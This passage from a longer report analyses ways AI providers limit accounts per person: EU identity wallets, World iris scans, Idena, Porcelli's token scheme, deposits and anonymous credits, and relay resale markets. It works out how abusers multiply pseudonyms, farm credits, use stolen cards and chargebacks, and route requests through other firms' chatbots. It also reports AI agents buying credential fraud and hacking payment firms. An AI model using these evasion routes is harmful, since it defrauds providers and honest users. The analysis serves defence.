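Proofs from government documents are at an earlier stage. The European wallets are due in December 2026, and their core software library includes Longfellow as an option, with documentation for in-person use. The reference app, which member states can use as a model, does not enable it. The Commission has also urged member states to offer an age-checking app by the end of the year. Zero-knowledge proofs are the preferred method in the app's specification, but it also allows batches of single-use statements. The issuer has seen every statement, so it could identify a user if a website sent hers back.

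## Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood shows that a user is a real person whom the issuer has not already counted. Unlike identification, it does not tell the provider the user's name or age. A CAPTCHA is weaker because one person can solve as many as they have time for. According to Porcelli, by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs for customers for as little as a dollar per thousand. A program now passes one widely used type in no more attempts than a person needs.

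A provider can enforce a quota or a ban without knowing who a new user is, as long as it knows that she does not already have an account and that it has not banned her.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements for an anonymous credential that proves its holder is a person. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and use expiry dates or repeat checks to limit the harm when someone sells or steals it. Users must also be able to use a separate pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can trace them across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

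The issuer can meet both requirements by keeping a list of public keys. Each person who enrols adds exactly one key to the list and keeps the matching private key secret. When she opens an account, her software proves in zero knowledge that she holds the private key for some entry on the list. It also computes a nullifier from her credential and the provider's name, so the provider can detect any attempt to open a second account. This nullifier stays the same from month to month, so a ban can last as long as the credential does. But the provider can also link everything she does on its service, as it can with any ordinary account.

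Adler and colleagues argue that personhood credentials would stop banned abusers from repeatedly returning, and would let a company offer one free trial per person without tracking anybody. They also expect credentials to be hard to buy, because each person has only one and so loses more by selling it. This is plausible for people who use the services. But someone who never uses AI loses nothing by selling access to it, and Adler and colleagues have no data on how many people would sell.

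A credential also cannot show who uses an account after sign-up. Adler and colleagues accept that a holder could hand a verified account to an AI agent. If a service let one credential verify unlimited accounts, they expect "authentication farms" would appear, where people pass the check and then give the accounts to bots.

A single issuer would give the tightest limit on accounts per person, but anyone who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers, even though a person could then get one account through each. A few extra accounts matter little to a provider worried about thousands, but they matter more when the provider wants to keep out one dangerous person, who could return through another issuer.

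An issuer could also create credentials for people who do not exist. Adler and colleagues also worry that dishonest websites might ask for a passport while pretending to renew a credential, and that readers might dismiss whatever unverified people write. Some of the authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World, the largest existing scheme. Adler and colleagues state that they do not endorse any particular scheme.

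Proof of personhood depends on whether the issuer can tell if it has seen a person before. It could ask existing members to vouch for newcomers, but somebody with several circles of friends might collect several credentials. The other methods use people's bodies, their attention or their government's records.

### Iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, recognises people by their irises. According to Freethink's *How proof-of-human tech could save the internet*, a person visits a location with an Orb, a spherical camera that scans their eyes in about ten seconds and turns each iris pattern into a code. If the code is new to the network, the person receives a World ID, stored in an app on their phone.

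Two scans of the same iris may differ slightly, as Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* points out, so the system needs a threshold for how similar two codes must be to count as one person. Setting it gets harder as the network grows, because a newcomer's code has to differ from everyone else's. If the codes of two different people matched by chance once in a billion comparisons (an invented rate), about 1.8% of newcomers would be wrongly turned away when the network had 18 million members, and 63% when it had a billion. World therefore needs a body part with a lot of detail, which Dock's *Inside World ID* gives as one of its reasons for choosing the iris. *The Orb's Eye*, by Annett, Keagle and Giordano, gives the length of the code as 12,800 digits.

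World says about 17.9 million people had joined by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). This figure appears to count only verified people. World also issues IDs to people who have not visited an Orb, and in April 2025 it reported 26.1 million IDs but only 12.35 million verified people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) notes that 17.9 million is less than 2% of the billion people the company originally planned to verify.

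In October 2026, World made its ID app available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. An AI provider that required a World ID would therefore turn away most of its customers.

Data protection authorities have objected to how World handles the scans. The Bavaria Data Protection Authority (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024, and ordered it to erase some of the codes it had collected. World now describes a system based on multi-party computation, which lets several parties compare codes without any of them seeing a complete one.

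Spain's regulator temporarily halted World's operations in 2024 after complaints that it had collected data from minors and that people could not withdraw their consent. A court upheld the decision, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). In February 2026 the regulator warned World's developer, Tools for Humanity, that a planned relaunch in Barcelona could break EU law. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* describes the warning as a precaution, not a finding that the company had done anything wrong. Italy's regulator gave a similar warning before any Orb was operating there, according to Biometric Update's *EU data protection bodies bring the gavel down on biometric privacy violations*. Adler and colleagues note that authorities elsewhere have lifted some earlier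 restrictions.

The complaint about consent raises a problem that better security cannot solve. If World erases a person's iris code, it can't recognise them if they return, so a banned user could have their code erased and enrol again. If it keeps the code, people who regret taking part cannot fully withdraw.

World also gives people small amounts of its cryptocurrency for enrolling. Critics call this bribing people to hand over sensitive data, according to The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*. The payments may also weaken the check, since someone who enrolled for a small payment might sell their ID for another. In April 2026, World added ways to replace keys and recover lost access, according to ForkLog. Depending on how recovery works, a seller might be able to take an ID back from the buyer, which would make bought IDs less reliable.

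A provider that relied on World would also depend on one company, Tools for Humanity. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) criticises the company for praising decentralisation while putting itself at the centre of the system. In June 2026 the company was laying off staff, and InternetUA reported that its head of information security and its head of legal affairs and privacy had recently left.

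### Tests that everyone takes at once

Idena, the blockchain project, needed neither iris scans nor identity documents, because nobody could sit two of its simultaneous tests at once.

The tests could show that there were as many people as accounts, but not that each person controlled their own account. Porcelli cites research by Ohlhaver and colleagues, who found that Idena had split into hidden pools. Organisers ran most of these pools and paid members for the use of their keys, if they offered anything at all. In May 2022, 23 entities held roughly 40% or more of all accounts. Idena had several thousand members around that time, according to Adler and colleagues. If it had 5,000, the 23 entities would have held about 87 accounts each on average.

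Gaining control of 40% of a large system would be much harder, but an abuser of AI services needs a far smaller share. In a country of 50 million people, 10,000 sellers would be one person in 5,000.

Simultaneous tests also stop working once a program can pass them, because an abuser can run a thousand copies at once. The tests would have to stay easy for nearly everyone but too hard for AI, and CAPTCHAs have already failed to do that.

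### State identity records

Governments already keep records in which each resident should appear only once. The EU's digital identity wallets will hold each resident's person identification data (PID), a signed record that must be unique within the member state. According to Porcelli, a European Commission discussion paper accepts that holding a PID would be enough to indicate that someone is human, as long as a rate limit prevents reuse.

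A check based on state records avoids a new round of enrolment and a new biometric database. However, the rule on uniqueness applies within each member state, so a person with papers from two states might count twice. The check would also do little against a government that issued records to people who do not exist, and some of the accounts that OpenAI has banned had apparent links to a government.

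A user who showed her PID directly to an AI provider would lose much of her anonymity, because websites can recognise the record if she shows it again. From 24 December 2026, any company that wants to request data from a wallet must register with the authorities. Registration may be acceptable for a large AI provider, but less so for a small website.

### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli's Clear Human Web, a proposal last revised on 31 October 2026, avoids both problems by placing an issuer between the wallet and the websites. Only the issuer asks for the PID, so on Porcelli's reading of the rules, only the issuer has to register.

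Once per epoch, the user's browser asks the issuer for tokens. The issuer asks her wallet for the PID, without her name or any other personal detail, and for a pseudonym that the wallet creates for this issuer. It checks that the PID is genuine and still valid, and records the pseudonym. It then signs k tokens blindly, as in Privacy Pass, so it can't recognise them later.

When a user visits an AI service, the provider asks for a token from an issuer it accepts. Her browser spends one, and the provider opens a time-limited session. During the session, she can ask as many questions as the provider's rate limit allows without spending another token. Her unspent tokens expire at the end of the epoch, when the issuer changes its key.

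The design limits how many visitors one person can appear to be:

N(p, s, e) ≤ Σ kᵢ

Here N(p, s, e) is the number of distinct visitors that person p can appear as on site s during epoch e. The sum runs over every issuer i that the site accepts, and kᵢ is the number of tokens that issuer gives each person. If a provider accepts three issuers and each gives a person ten tokens, that person can appear as at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 visitors. If the provider also ends each session after 24 hours and allows 20 requests an hour per session, that person can send at most 30 × 24 × 20 = 14,400 requests per epoch.

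k would have to be much higher than ten, because people would use the same tokens on every participating website. Someone who opens 30 sessions a day needs 900 tokens a month and could use them all at one AI provider. An issuer that served only AI providers could set a lower limit, but it would then learn who was probably using AI.

The bound holds only if every issuer counts honestly and each person has one pseudonym at each issuer. Today's wallets do not enforce the second condition. A user can create more pseudonyms and collect another k tokens with each one if she shows her PID again. With 334 pseudonyms at each of the three issuers, one person could collect 10,020 tokens.

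An issuer could instead count how often it sees the same PID. This would rely on the feature that makes a PID bad for privacy, and it would stop working if wallets started holding batches of PID copies and showing each copy only once. Even limiting each wallet to one pseudonym per issuer might not be enough, because a person can have several wallets, each with its own pseudonyms.

Bans are as difficult in this design as with other Privacy Pass tokens. The provider can end an abusive session, but it cannot refuse the same person's next token. In the version Porcelli ultimately wants, the user's software would derive one pseudonym from her PID, the site and the epoch. She would appear only once on each site, and the provider could refuse her until the epoch ended. No wallet can yet produce the necessary proof.

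Stored tokens also work on any site that accepts their issuer, so a dishonest website could take its visitors' tokens and redeem them at an AI provider. The provider could prevent this by requiring tokens made for its own site, but users would then have to collect them during the visit, which would tell the issuer when they were online.

### How many people an abuser needs

If a limit of k identities per person works, the imaginary campaign needs 10,000/k willing people to open its 10,000 accounts. Because it replaces each account three times, it needs 40,000/k people in total if all 40 days fall within one epoch.

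What those people would charge is uncertain. Porcelli cites a study by Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents offer people money for tasks. The tasks included credential fraud and getting around authentication, at a median of $25. Suppose that a person would sell their whole allowance for one epoch, from every issuer the provider accepts, for the same amount:

| Arrangement | Identities per person | People needed at the start | People needed in total | Cost per account |
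|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer, k = 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 | $25.00 |
| One issuer, k = 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 4,000 | $2.50 |
| Three issuers, k = 10 | 30 | 334 | 1,334 | $0.83 |
| One issuer, k = 900 | 900 | 12 | 45 | $0.03 |
| No limit on pseudonyms | Unlimited | 1 | 1 | Almost nothing |

Each account earned $1 in the earlier example, so with k set at ten, the campaign would lose money if the provider accepted one issuer but make a small profit if it accepted three. A provider that added two issuers to include more honest users could make abuse profitable again.

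A provider that accepts several issuers can limit how many people enrol with more than one by choosing issuers that serve different people, as Adler and colleagues suggest. If one issuer accepts only residents of France and another only residents of Poland, few people can enrol with both. The provider then reaches more users, while most abusers still have to find a new person each time they reach the account limit.

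Recruitment may be a greater obstacle than the price. Someone has to find 40,000 people, pay them and keep their credentials working, whereas Idena's organisers probably controlled no more than a few thousand accounts in total. Shorter epochs would make recruitment easier, because each seller would receive a new allowance more often. If k were one and a new epoch began every ten days, 10,000 people could supply all 40,000 accounts, though they would probably want to be paid more than once.

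A banned person who wants to return needs only one seller or helpful relative to provide another credential. Identity checks have the same weakness, because people can pay stand-ins to pass them, but proof of personhood makes the banned person find someone else without the provider having to collect a passport.

### What honest users risk

People cannot replace their irises if World's iris codes leak. Someone who stole the codes and could scan a person's eyes might be able to tell whether that person had enrolled. The EU wallet avoids this risk but gives more power to the state.

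A government that revokes a person's PID also stops them from collecting new tokens. Under the Clear Human Web, they could use the tokens they already had until the end of the epoch, then would lose access to every site that accepted nothing else. A state that ran the issuer, or obtained its records, would also know who collected tokens and how often, although not where they spent them. Tokens are much better for a dissident than giving an AI provider her passport, but she still depends on the government she fears for access. Adler and colleagues warn that hostile governments might refuse credentials to their critics.

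Many other people would be unable to get a credential at all. Adler and colleagues put the number of people without official identity documents at around 850 million. According to the World Bank's *Global Dataset*, about 635 million live in countries whose identity systems do not support digital verification. The Clear Human Web would exclude anyone without a PID, which means nearly everyone outside the EU, and anyone without a device that can run the wallet. Nearly everyone has an iris to scan, but scanning it requires an Orb nearby.

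Losing a phone that holds a credential can be a problem too. To protect privacy, an issuer may choose not to record which credential belongs to whom, but then it can't tell which one to cancel when somebody reports a loss. If it issues a replacement anyway, people can pretend to lose their credentials and collect several. If it refuses, it locks out people who really lost theirs. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that they would wait only until the next renewal.

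A strict limit of one credential per person could make a wrongful ban last much longer. Someone who loses an account protected by a phone check can buy another number, but under this limit they could not get a second credential. The ChatGPT subscriber who said that OpenAI had wrongly linked them to a closed account lost their appeal in about an hour. With such a limit, a decision like that could shut someone out of a major AI service permanently.

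Providers could let bans expire, or hear appeals from users who prove in zero knowledge, without giving their names, that they hold the credential behind a banned account. Accepting credentials from a second issuer would also give wrongly banned users another chance, but it would do the same for everyone banned for good reason.

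## Payments, deposits and other costs of entry

Phone codes, documents and iris scans all depend on somebody who can tell people apart. A provider that charges for each account does not need to tell them apart, because an abuser who wants a thousand accounts has to pay a thousand times. But most ways of paying online reveal the payer's name, and a price high enough to stop abusers may also exclude legitimate users who are poor.

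### Four kinds of cost

Charging for every model token removes the main reason to open many accounts, since the same traffic costs the same amount whether it comes from one account or ten. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's *ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal for anonymous AI payments, one participant pointed out that most providers would accept any amount of spam if the sender paid for every request. Charging per request protects the provider's finances but not the people who receive the spam.

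A subscription charges a flat fee for each account. Claude's paid plans for individuals cost $20 to $200 a month, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Flat fees make it expensive to run thousands of lightly used accounts, but people who use an account to its limit get more for their money. The blogger gogoduck912, who has written about the resale of AI access in China, notes that a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost thousands of dollars at the per-token price.

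A refundable deposit costs honest users nothing in the end, because users lose it only if the provider catches them breaking the rules. It could suit free services, where a spammer would have to lock up money for every account.

Providers can also require computing work instead of payment. The provider sends a random number, and the user's software tries values until the hash of the two together starts with, say, 20 binary zeros. That takes about a million attempts on average, but the provider can check the answer by computing one hash. The user needs no bank and reveals nothing about herself.

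Computing time is too cheap for puzzles to work as an entry fee. Suppose a puzzle takes an old phone ten seconds to solve and a rented server core two seconds, and the core costs one cent an hour (all invented figures). The imaginary campaign from earlier, which had to pass the check 40,000 times, would need about 22 hours of computing, which would cost 22 cents. A puzzle that cost the campaign $1 per account would take the phone almost three weeks. Easier puzzles can still slow down a sudden flood of requests.

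None of these costs keeps out a banned person who is willing to pay again.

### Why a price does not stop a rare harmful request

The damage someone can do with an AI model depends little on how many tokens they use. In November 2026, a thief used AI hacking agents against 26 payment and affiliate companies for about $3 per target, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). More than 400,000 of the stolen cards had not expired. Tom's Guide's *Hackers spent just $200 using AI*, which appears to describe the same theft, puts the total cost at about $200, or roughly 0.03 cents per card.

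If AI had cost a hundred times as much, the thief would still have paid less than three cents per card, while an ordinary $20 monthly subscription would have cost $2,000. The thief's costs were not unusually low. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes another case in which attackers used Claude and two Chinese models.

A deposit can do somewhat better, because its size need not depend on how much computing a request takes. If the provider catches a share q of such requests, a deposit S deters anyone whose expected gain is less than

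q × S

To deter a crime worth $10,000 that the provider detects half the time, a deposit would have to exceed $20,000. Hardly any honest user could put up that much to use a chatbot.

### A card payment is also an identity check

Banks check their customers' identities before issuing cards, so a provider that requires card payment relies on those checks. The provider or its payment company usually receives a name, a billing address and a card number. The bank, and anyone who shares the account, can see which AI company was paid. Crapis and Buterin object that paying by card links every request to a real-world identity.

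It does not have to if the provider gives its subscribers unlinkable tokens, as Brave and Kagi do.

Requiring card payment also excludes some people. According to gogoduck912, most Chinese developers cannot get an international credit card. Professional abusers have less trouble paying by card. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found merchants who sell virtual cards designed to pass American and European billing checks.

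Prepaid cards can offer more privacy, especially if the buyer pays cash and does not have to give a name. But Lenhard lists them among abusers' tools, because each card holds only a fixed sum. A provider that bills customers after they use the service cannot collect more than the card's remaining balance. Charging in advance avoids this problem and gives the provider less need to know who is paying.

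Cryptocurrency payments do not go through a bank, and the payer cannot reverse them. But most blockchains are public, and many people buy their coins from an exchange that has checked their identity. Paying separately for each request would leave a public record of when someone used the service, and Crapis and Buterin add that it would be far too slow and expensive.

### Anonymous credits from a single deposit

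Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, propose that users pay once and then make thousands of requests that nobody can link to the payment or to each other. The user's software picks a secret k and sends a deposit D to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. The contract adds a hash of k to a public list of depositors.

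Each request uses up one numbered ticket, starting with number 0. The software proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret behind some entry on the list, and that the deposit can cover the request:

(i + 1) × Cmax ≤ D + R

Here i is the ticket number, Cmax is the most one request can cost, and R is the user's total refunds so far. The provider answers the request, calculates the actual cost and signs a refund for the difference.

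Suppose a user deposits $100, the maximum cost is $0.50, and every request actually costs $0.20. Before she has any refunds, the rule lets her use 200 tickets, because 200 × 0.50 = 100. Each answer then brings a refund of $0.30. If she waits for each refund before sending the next request, she has i refunds when she reaches ticket i, and the rule becomes

0.50 × (i + 1) ≤ 100 + 0.30 × i

This holds as long as i is no greater than 497.5. Tickets are numbered from 0, so the last valid one is number 497 and she can make 498 requests, which cost her $99.60. The remaining 40 cents would pay for two more requests at the usual price, but the provider cannot accept another request that might cost 50 cents.

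In this design, each of the user's first 200 requests has its own ticket, so she can send them all at once. Anonymous Credit Tokens, the hidden-balance design, does not allow this.

### The double-spending trap

A user might try to spend the same ticket on two different requests. To prevent this, her software computes a number a = Hash(k, i) for each ticket and sends a hash of a as the nullifier. It also turns the message into a number x and sends

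y = k + a × x

This is the equation of a straight line with slope a and height k at x = 0. One point on the line does not reveal k, because a line through that point could have any slope. Two points determine the line and therefore k.

For example, let the secret be 42 and the slope 17, and keep only remainders after division by 101. A message with x = 3 gives 42 + 17 × 3 = 93. If the user spends the same ticket on a message with x = 10, she gets 42 + 17 × 10 = 212, which leaves a remainder of 10. Both requests have the same nullifier, so the provider notices the reuse and compares the points (3, 93) and (10, 10).

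The slope is the difference in height divided by the difference in x, or (10 − 93) / (10 − 3) = −83/7. In remainders after division by 101, −83 is the same as 18, and dividing by 7 is the same as multiplying by 29, because 7 × 29 = 203 leaves a remainder of 1. The slope is therefore 18 × 29 = 522, which leaves a remainder of 17. At x = 0, the line's height is 93 − 17 × 3 = 42, which is the user's secret.

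Anyone who learns the secret can claim her deposit. Resending the same message after a lost connection is harmless because it produces the same point. But a user who restores an old backup could accidentally reuse a ticket with a different message. Besides losing her deposit, she would lose her privacy, because the provider can use k to compute the nullifier of every ticket she has ever spent, link all her requests and find her entry on the list of depositors. Software for this system would have to track used tickets carefully, especially if somebody used it on both a phone and a laptop.

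A dishonest user might even spend a ticket twice on purpose. A participant in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion, who had worked on the Lightning payment network, described a provider that collects its money after every tenth request. A user could make nine requests, spend a ticket twice and try to claim her own deposit before the provider does. Another participant, 4aelius, suggested freezing forfeited deposits for a while so that the provider has time to submit its claims. That seems necessary, because otherwise a user who claimed the deposit first would profit from cheating.

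### A deposit that the provider can burn

The trap catches users who spend too much, but not those who ask for help with a weapon, so Crapis and Buterin add a separate policy deposit, S. If a request breaks the provider's rules, the provider can have the contract destroy S but cannot keep the money, so it has no financial incentive to accuse honest users. Each destroyed deposit appears on the blockchain with the nullifier of the offending request and, optionally, a reason or a hash of the evidence, so outsiders can see how often a provider destroys deposits.

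A provider can still burn a deposit by mistake, and because it loses only a customer when it does, it may not try hard enough to avoid such mistakes. Suppose the policy deposit is $50 and the provider's screening program misjudges one harmless request in 10,000 (both figures are invented). Over the 498 requests in the example, about 5% of honest users would lose their $50, an average loss of almost $2.50 per honest user on top of about $100 of use.

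The public record would do little to reveal such errors. A high rate of burned deposits could mean that the provider is careless or that it attracts many abusers. Outsiders would have to read the requests to tell which, but publishing a request might reveal an innocent person's question about her health. Publishing only a hash of the request would protect her privacy, but outsiders could not use it to judge the case.

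An appeal is difficult for the same reason. The user could prove anonymously that the request was hers, but the facts that would clear her, such as being a toxicologist at a particular hospital, might identify her. The contract would also have destroyed the money before she could appeal. A fairer version would freeze S for a month and let an independent reviewer decide, with the option of judging the request on its text alone.

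The proposal also does not explain how the contract could identify which deposit to burn. The provider gives the contract a nullifier, which is supposed to reveal nothing about the deposit it belongs to. One solution would be to make every user prove, before she withdraws S or makes another request, that none of the burned nullifiers came from her secret, as with an anonymous blocklist.

### Objections to the proposal

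One objection is that deposits are public. Anyone can see that a blockchain address paid into the contract, and an exchange may know who owns that address. If a new depositor's first request arrives a few minutes later, the provider can guess whose it is. The commenter who raised this also noted that the issuer of USDC, the digital dollars in Crapis and Buterin's example, can freeze them, and suggested hiding deposits inside a zero-knowledge system from the start. A simpler precaution would be for everyone to deposit the same amount and wait before using it, although this would not hide who had made a deposit.

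omarespejel, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, objected to the refunds. omarespejel, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the provider sees the length and timing of every answer as well as the refund, and may be able to group requests by user on that basis. An anonymous user also cannot dispute a refund that is too small without giving up her anonymity. omarespejel's alternative was to sell answers in a few fixed sizes, such as up to 256 or up to 512 model tokens, at a flat price. Users would pay an estimated 20–40% more for capacity that they did not use, but there would be no refunds to leak information or to cheat on.

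The extra cost is about a hundredfold, according to a reply that appears to be Buterin's. Its writer had to keep more than $5 available for the largest possible request, though the average request cost about a cent. The two estimates differ so much because omarespejel assumed that users can tell roughly how long an answer will be. That may be realistic for a translation but not for a research question, which might take 100 or 100,000 model tokens of reasoning.

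The same reply accepted that requests can reveal who sent them. It recommended sending them through a network that hides their origin and having a small model on the user's device remove personal details. Even if the provider linked 80% of someone's requests, the other 20% would stay anonymous. This is a sensible defence as long as the sensitive requests are all in that 20%.

In Crapis and Buterin's original version, the user's software has to prove that every refund so far is genuine, which would mean checking 497 signatures by the last request in the example. They also described a second version, in which the provider adds each refund to an encrypted total and signs the result, so the user only has to prove one signature. But omarespejel noticed that the user sent this encrypted total back with the next request, where the provider could recognise it. A simulation showed that the provider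 could reconstruct each user's entire chain of requests. Crapis then changed the design so that the user disguises the total each time. He also removed support for simultaneous requests from the second version for the time being, so it lost one advantage over Anonymous Credit Tokens.

Other participants doubted that anybody wanted such a system. One called it "a solution in search of a problem", arguing that people who care about privacy can run a model at home and that OpenAI already sells credits without a blockchain. Another replied that the hardware to run a top model costs around $50,000 and would sit idle most of the time. They did not expect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to adopt the system soon, but hoped that smaller, privacy-focused services would adopt it first.

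Existing implementations give the sceptics some support. One team reported launching a service in which users pay once and then sign in with the same cryptocurrency wallet. The service can link all of a user's requests, which the team considered acceptable because its customers wanted continuity. Another team built a demonstration of the Crapis–Buterin design but left out the rate limit and the double-spending trap, which let a provider trust an anonymous customer. Including them would have made the demonstration slower and more complex.

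### Farmed credits, stolen cards and chargebacks

Abusers do not always pay a provider's asking price. Lenhard, a software engineer who had dealt with this abuse at an AI company, investigated Chinese "relays", which sell access to American models below the official price. Some relay operators open accounts in bulk to collect free credits. Others pay with stolen cards, or use the service and then dispute the payment so that the bank takes the money back from the provider (a chargeback).

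The ten cheapest relays that Lenhard tracked had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard reported this as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but seems to have divided yuan by dollars without converting the currency. At seven yuan to the dollar, the buyer pays about $61, or less than two cents for each dollar of usage.

These discounts do not show how much of the supply comes from fraud, because an operator can also undercut the official price by buying a $200 subscription and reselling thousands of dollars' worth of usage from it. But to match a 98% discount this way, the operator would need about $10,000 of usage from every subscription just to break even. Stolen or free credit therefore seems a likely source for at least the cheapest offers.

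Lenhard's account of the methods is less certain than the prices. According to Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, the account's main source was a single Chinese forum thread, whose participants may have exaggerated. There is clearly demand, however. The ten busiest relays together receive 3.6 million visits a month, according to a passage of the investigation quoted by skybrian, although many visitors may have bought nothing.

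Free credits can make an account worth far more than the $1 in the earlier example. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller that charged 5–15% of the official price and attributed its low prices to bonus credits on the accounts it bought. In July 2026, Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, was offering $100 in credits. At that reseller's prices, those credits would sell for $5 to $15. Buying a phone code for 26 cents would barely reduce the profit, but buying a verified identity for around $50 would eliminate it.

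A provider can also offer less free credit. If the credit were $5, the reseller would earn only 25 to 75 cents from each account, and the same phone code would cost between a third and all of that. Many small companies may not be able to afford even a $5 credit. According to Fortune (2026), Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, said that token theft was making free trials too expensive for AI start-ups. Vo concluded the same after somebody turned her product into a round-the-clock computing service.

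Companies that give credits only to selected start-ups have a related problem, because a start-up may pass every check and then sell its credits. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) found unused credits on sale at 30–80% below face value, and one broker claimed it could supply $100,000 of usage a day.

Honest customers can end up paying for someone else's abuse. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* (2026) warns that thieves who take over an AI account can use its stored card to buy gifts, in purchases that look legitimate. Lenhard describes relays that send their customers' questions through other companies' unprotected support chatbots. A payment check at the AI provider cannot stop these relays, because the company that runs the chatbot is a genuine customer and receives the bill. Willison wants providers to let developers set a strict spending limit,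 which would at least cap the loss.

Banks are unlikely to abolish chargebacks, because chargebacks also protect people whose cards thieves have used. Cryptocurrency payments avoid chargebacks, but then a customer whose account the provider closes by mistake can't ask a bank to reverse the payment.

### What a subscription or deposit costs the campaign

If the imaginary campaign had to buy a $20 subscription for each of its 40,000 accounts, it would pay $800,000 and earn $40,000. Even if it reversed nine out of ten payments (an invented rate), each account would cost $2 on average, twice what it earns. A subscription would therefore stop this campaign unless the operator could get stolen cards for very little.

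A reseller faces a different calculation because it earns money by selling the subscription's usage. Suppose a $200 plan provides $4,000 of usage a month, and the reseller sells that usage at 10% of the official price. The account breaks even after half a month and brings in $400 if it lasts the whole month. If the provider closes it after ten days, it brings in only $133. Providers can therefore make resale unprofitable by detecting it sooner or allowing less usage per plan.

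With a $20 deposit, the operator's loss depends on how many accounts the provider catches. If the provider catches every account after ten days and keeps or burns the deposits, the campaign again loses $800,000. If it catches none, the operator needs only the original 10,000 accounts and gets all $200,000 back after 40 days. Borrowing that sum at 10% a year would cost about $2,200, less than the British phone codes. If the provider reliably catches abusive accounts, any deposit above the $1 that each account earns would be enough to make the campaign unprofitable.

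### What poorer users pay

For someone who earns $5 a day, a $20 monthly subscription would take about 13% of her income. She would eventually get a $20 deposit back, but she may not have four days' income to spare in the meantime, and losing it through a provider's mistake would hurt her much more than it would hurt a programmer in California.

The solvency rule adds to this burden. Suppose the largest possible request costs $5 and the average one costs a cent, roughly as in the reply to omarespejel. A user who deposits $100 can make 9,501 requests one after another, and about 5% of her money stays locked. A user who deposits $10 can make 501, and half of her money stays locked. Someone who can afford only $5 can make just one request, because her refund leaves her one cent short of the $5 needed for the next. A provider could help by letting users choose a lower maximum for short questions,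 although that would reveal a little about what they planned to ask.

A charity or library could also pay deposits for people who cannot afford them. It would lose money whenever one of those people broke the rules or the provider made a mistake, so it would probably want to know whom it was helping. Computing puzzles require no payment, but they take longest on the cheapest phones.

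## Resale of accounts that have passed the check

Every check described so far tests the person who opens an account, collects a token or pays the bill, but someone else may write the requests. A reseller takes requests from its customers and sends them to the provider through accounts it controls. The provider sees only the reseller's accounts, so it never checks the customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-linked laboratory. Claude helped because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic would have learned nothing about this customer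 by checking the account owner's passport.

### How the market works

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's May 2026 study based on desk research and informal conversations, describes a chain of separate businesses. Account suppliers open or buy accounts in bulk, with help from sellers of phone codes, payment cards and identity checks. Pool operators combine these accounts and replace the ones that providers close. A forwarding service, which Chinese developers call a "transfer station", passes each customer's request to an account in the pool and returns the answer. Some customers resell their access.

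Qian found that hardly anyone runs the whole chain, although Lenhard found that many operators run both a pool and a forwarding service. This division of labour makes the market hard to shut down. If a provider closes one forwarding service, the account suppliers and customers remain, and Qian estimates that a replacement can open within hours.

### The distillation campaigns

Some of the largest customers are AI companies that use the accounts for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than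 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax.

According to Anthropic, such companies get access through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, twice as many as the hypothetical campaign in this comparison. It mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

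Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its records. It says that other companies in the industry saw the same actors in some cases. The Chinese commerce ministry later defended distillation as a technique that companies use all over the world, according to 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column for ZDNet Korea. (안 discloses that he helps MiniMax sell its products in South Korea.)

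The 16 million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic does not say how long the accounts lasted. If each lasted 30 days, the average account had about 22 exchanges a day. An honest person could easily reach that number in an afternoon, so a daily limit loose enough for ordinary users would not have stopped the average account.

But if Anthropic closed most accounts after three days, the average was over 200 a day, and a limit might have stopped many of them. The average also varied widely between campaigns. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

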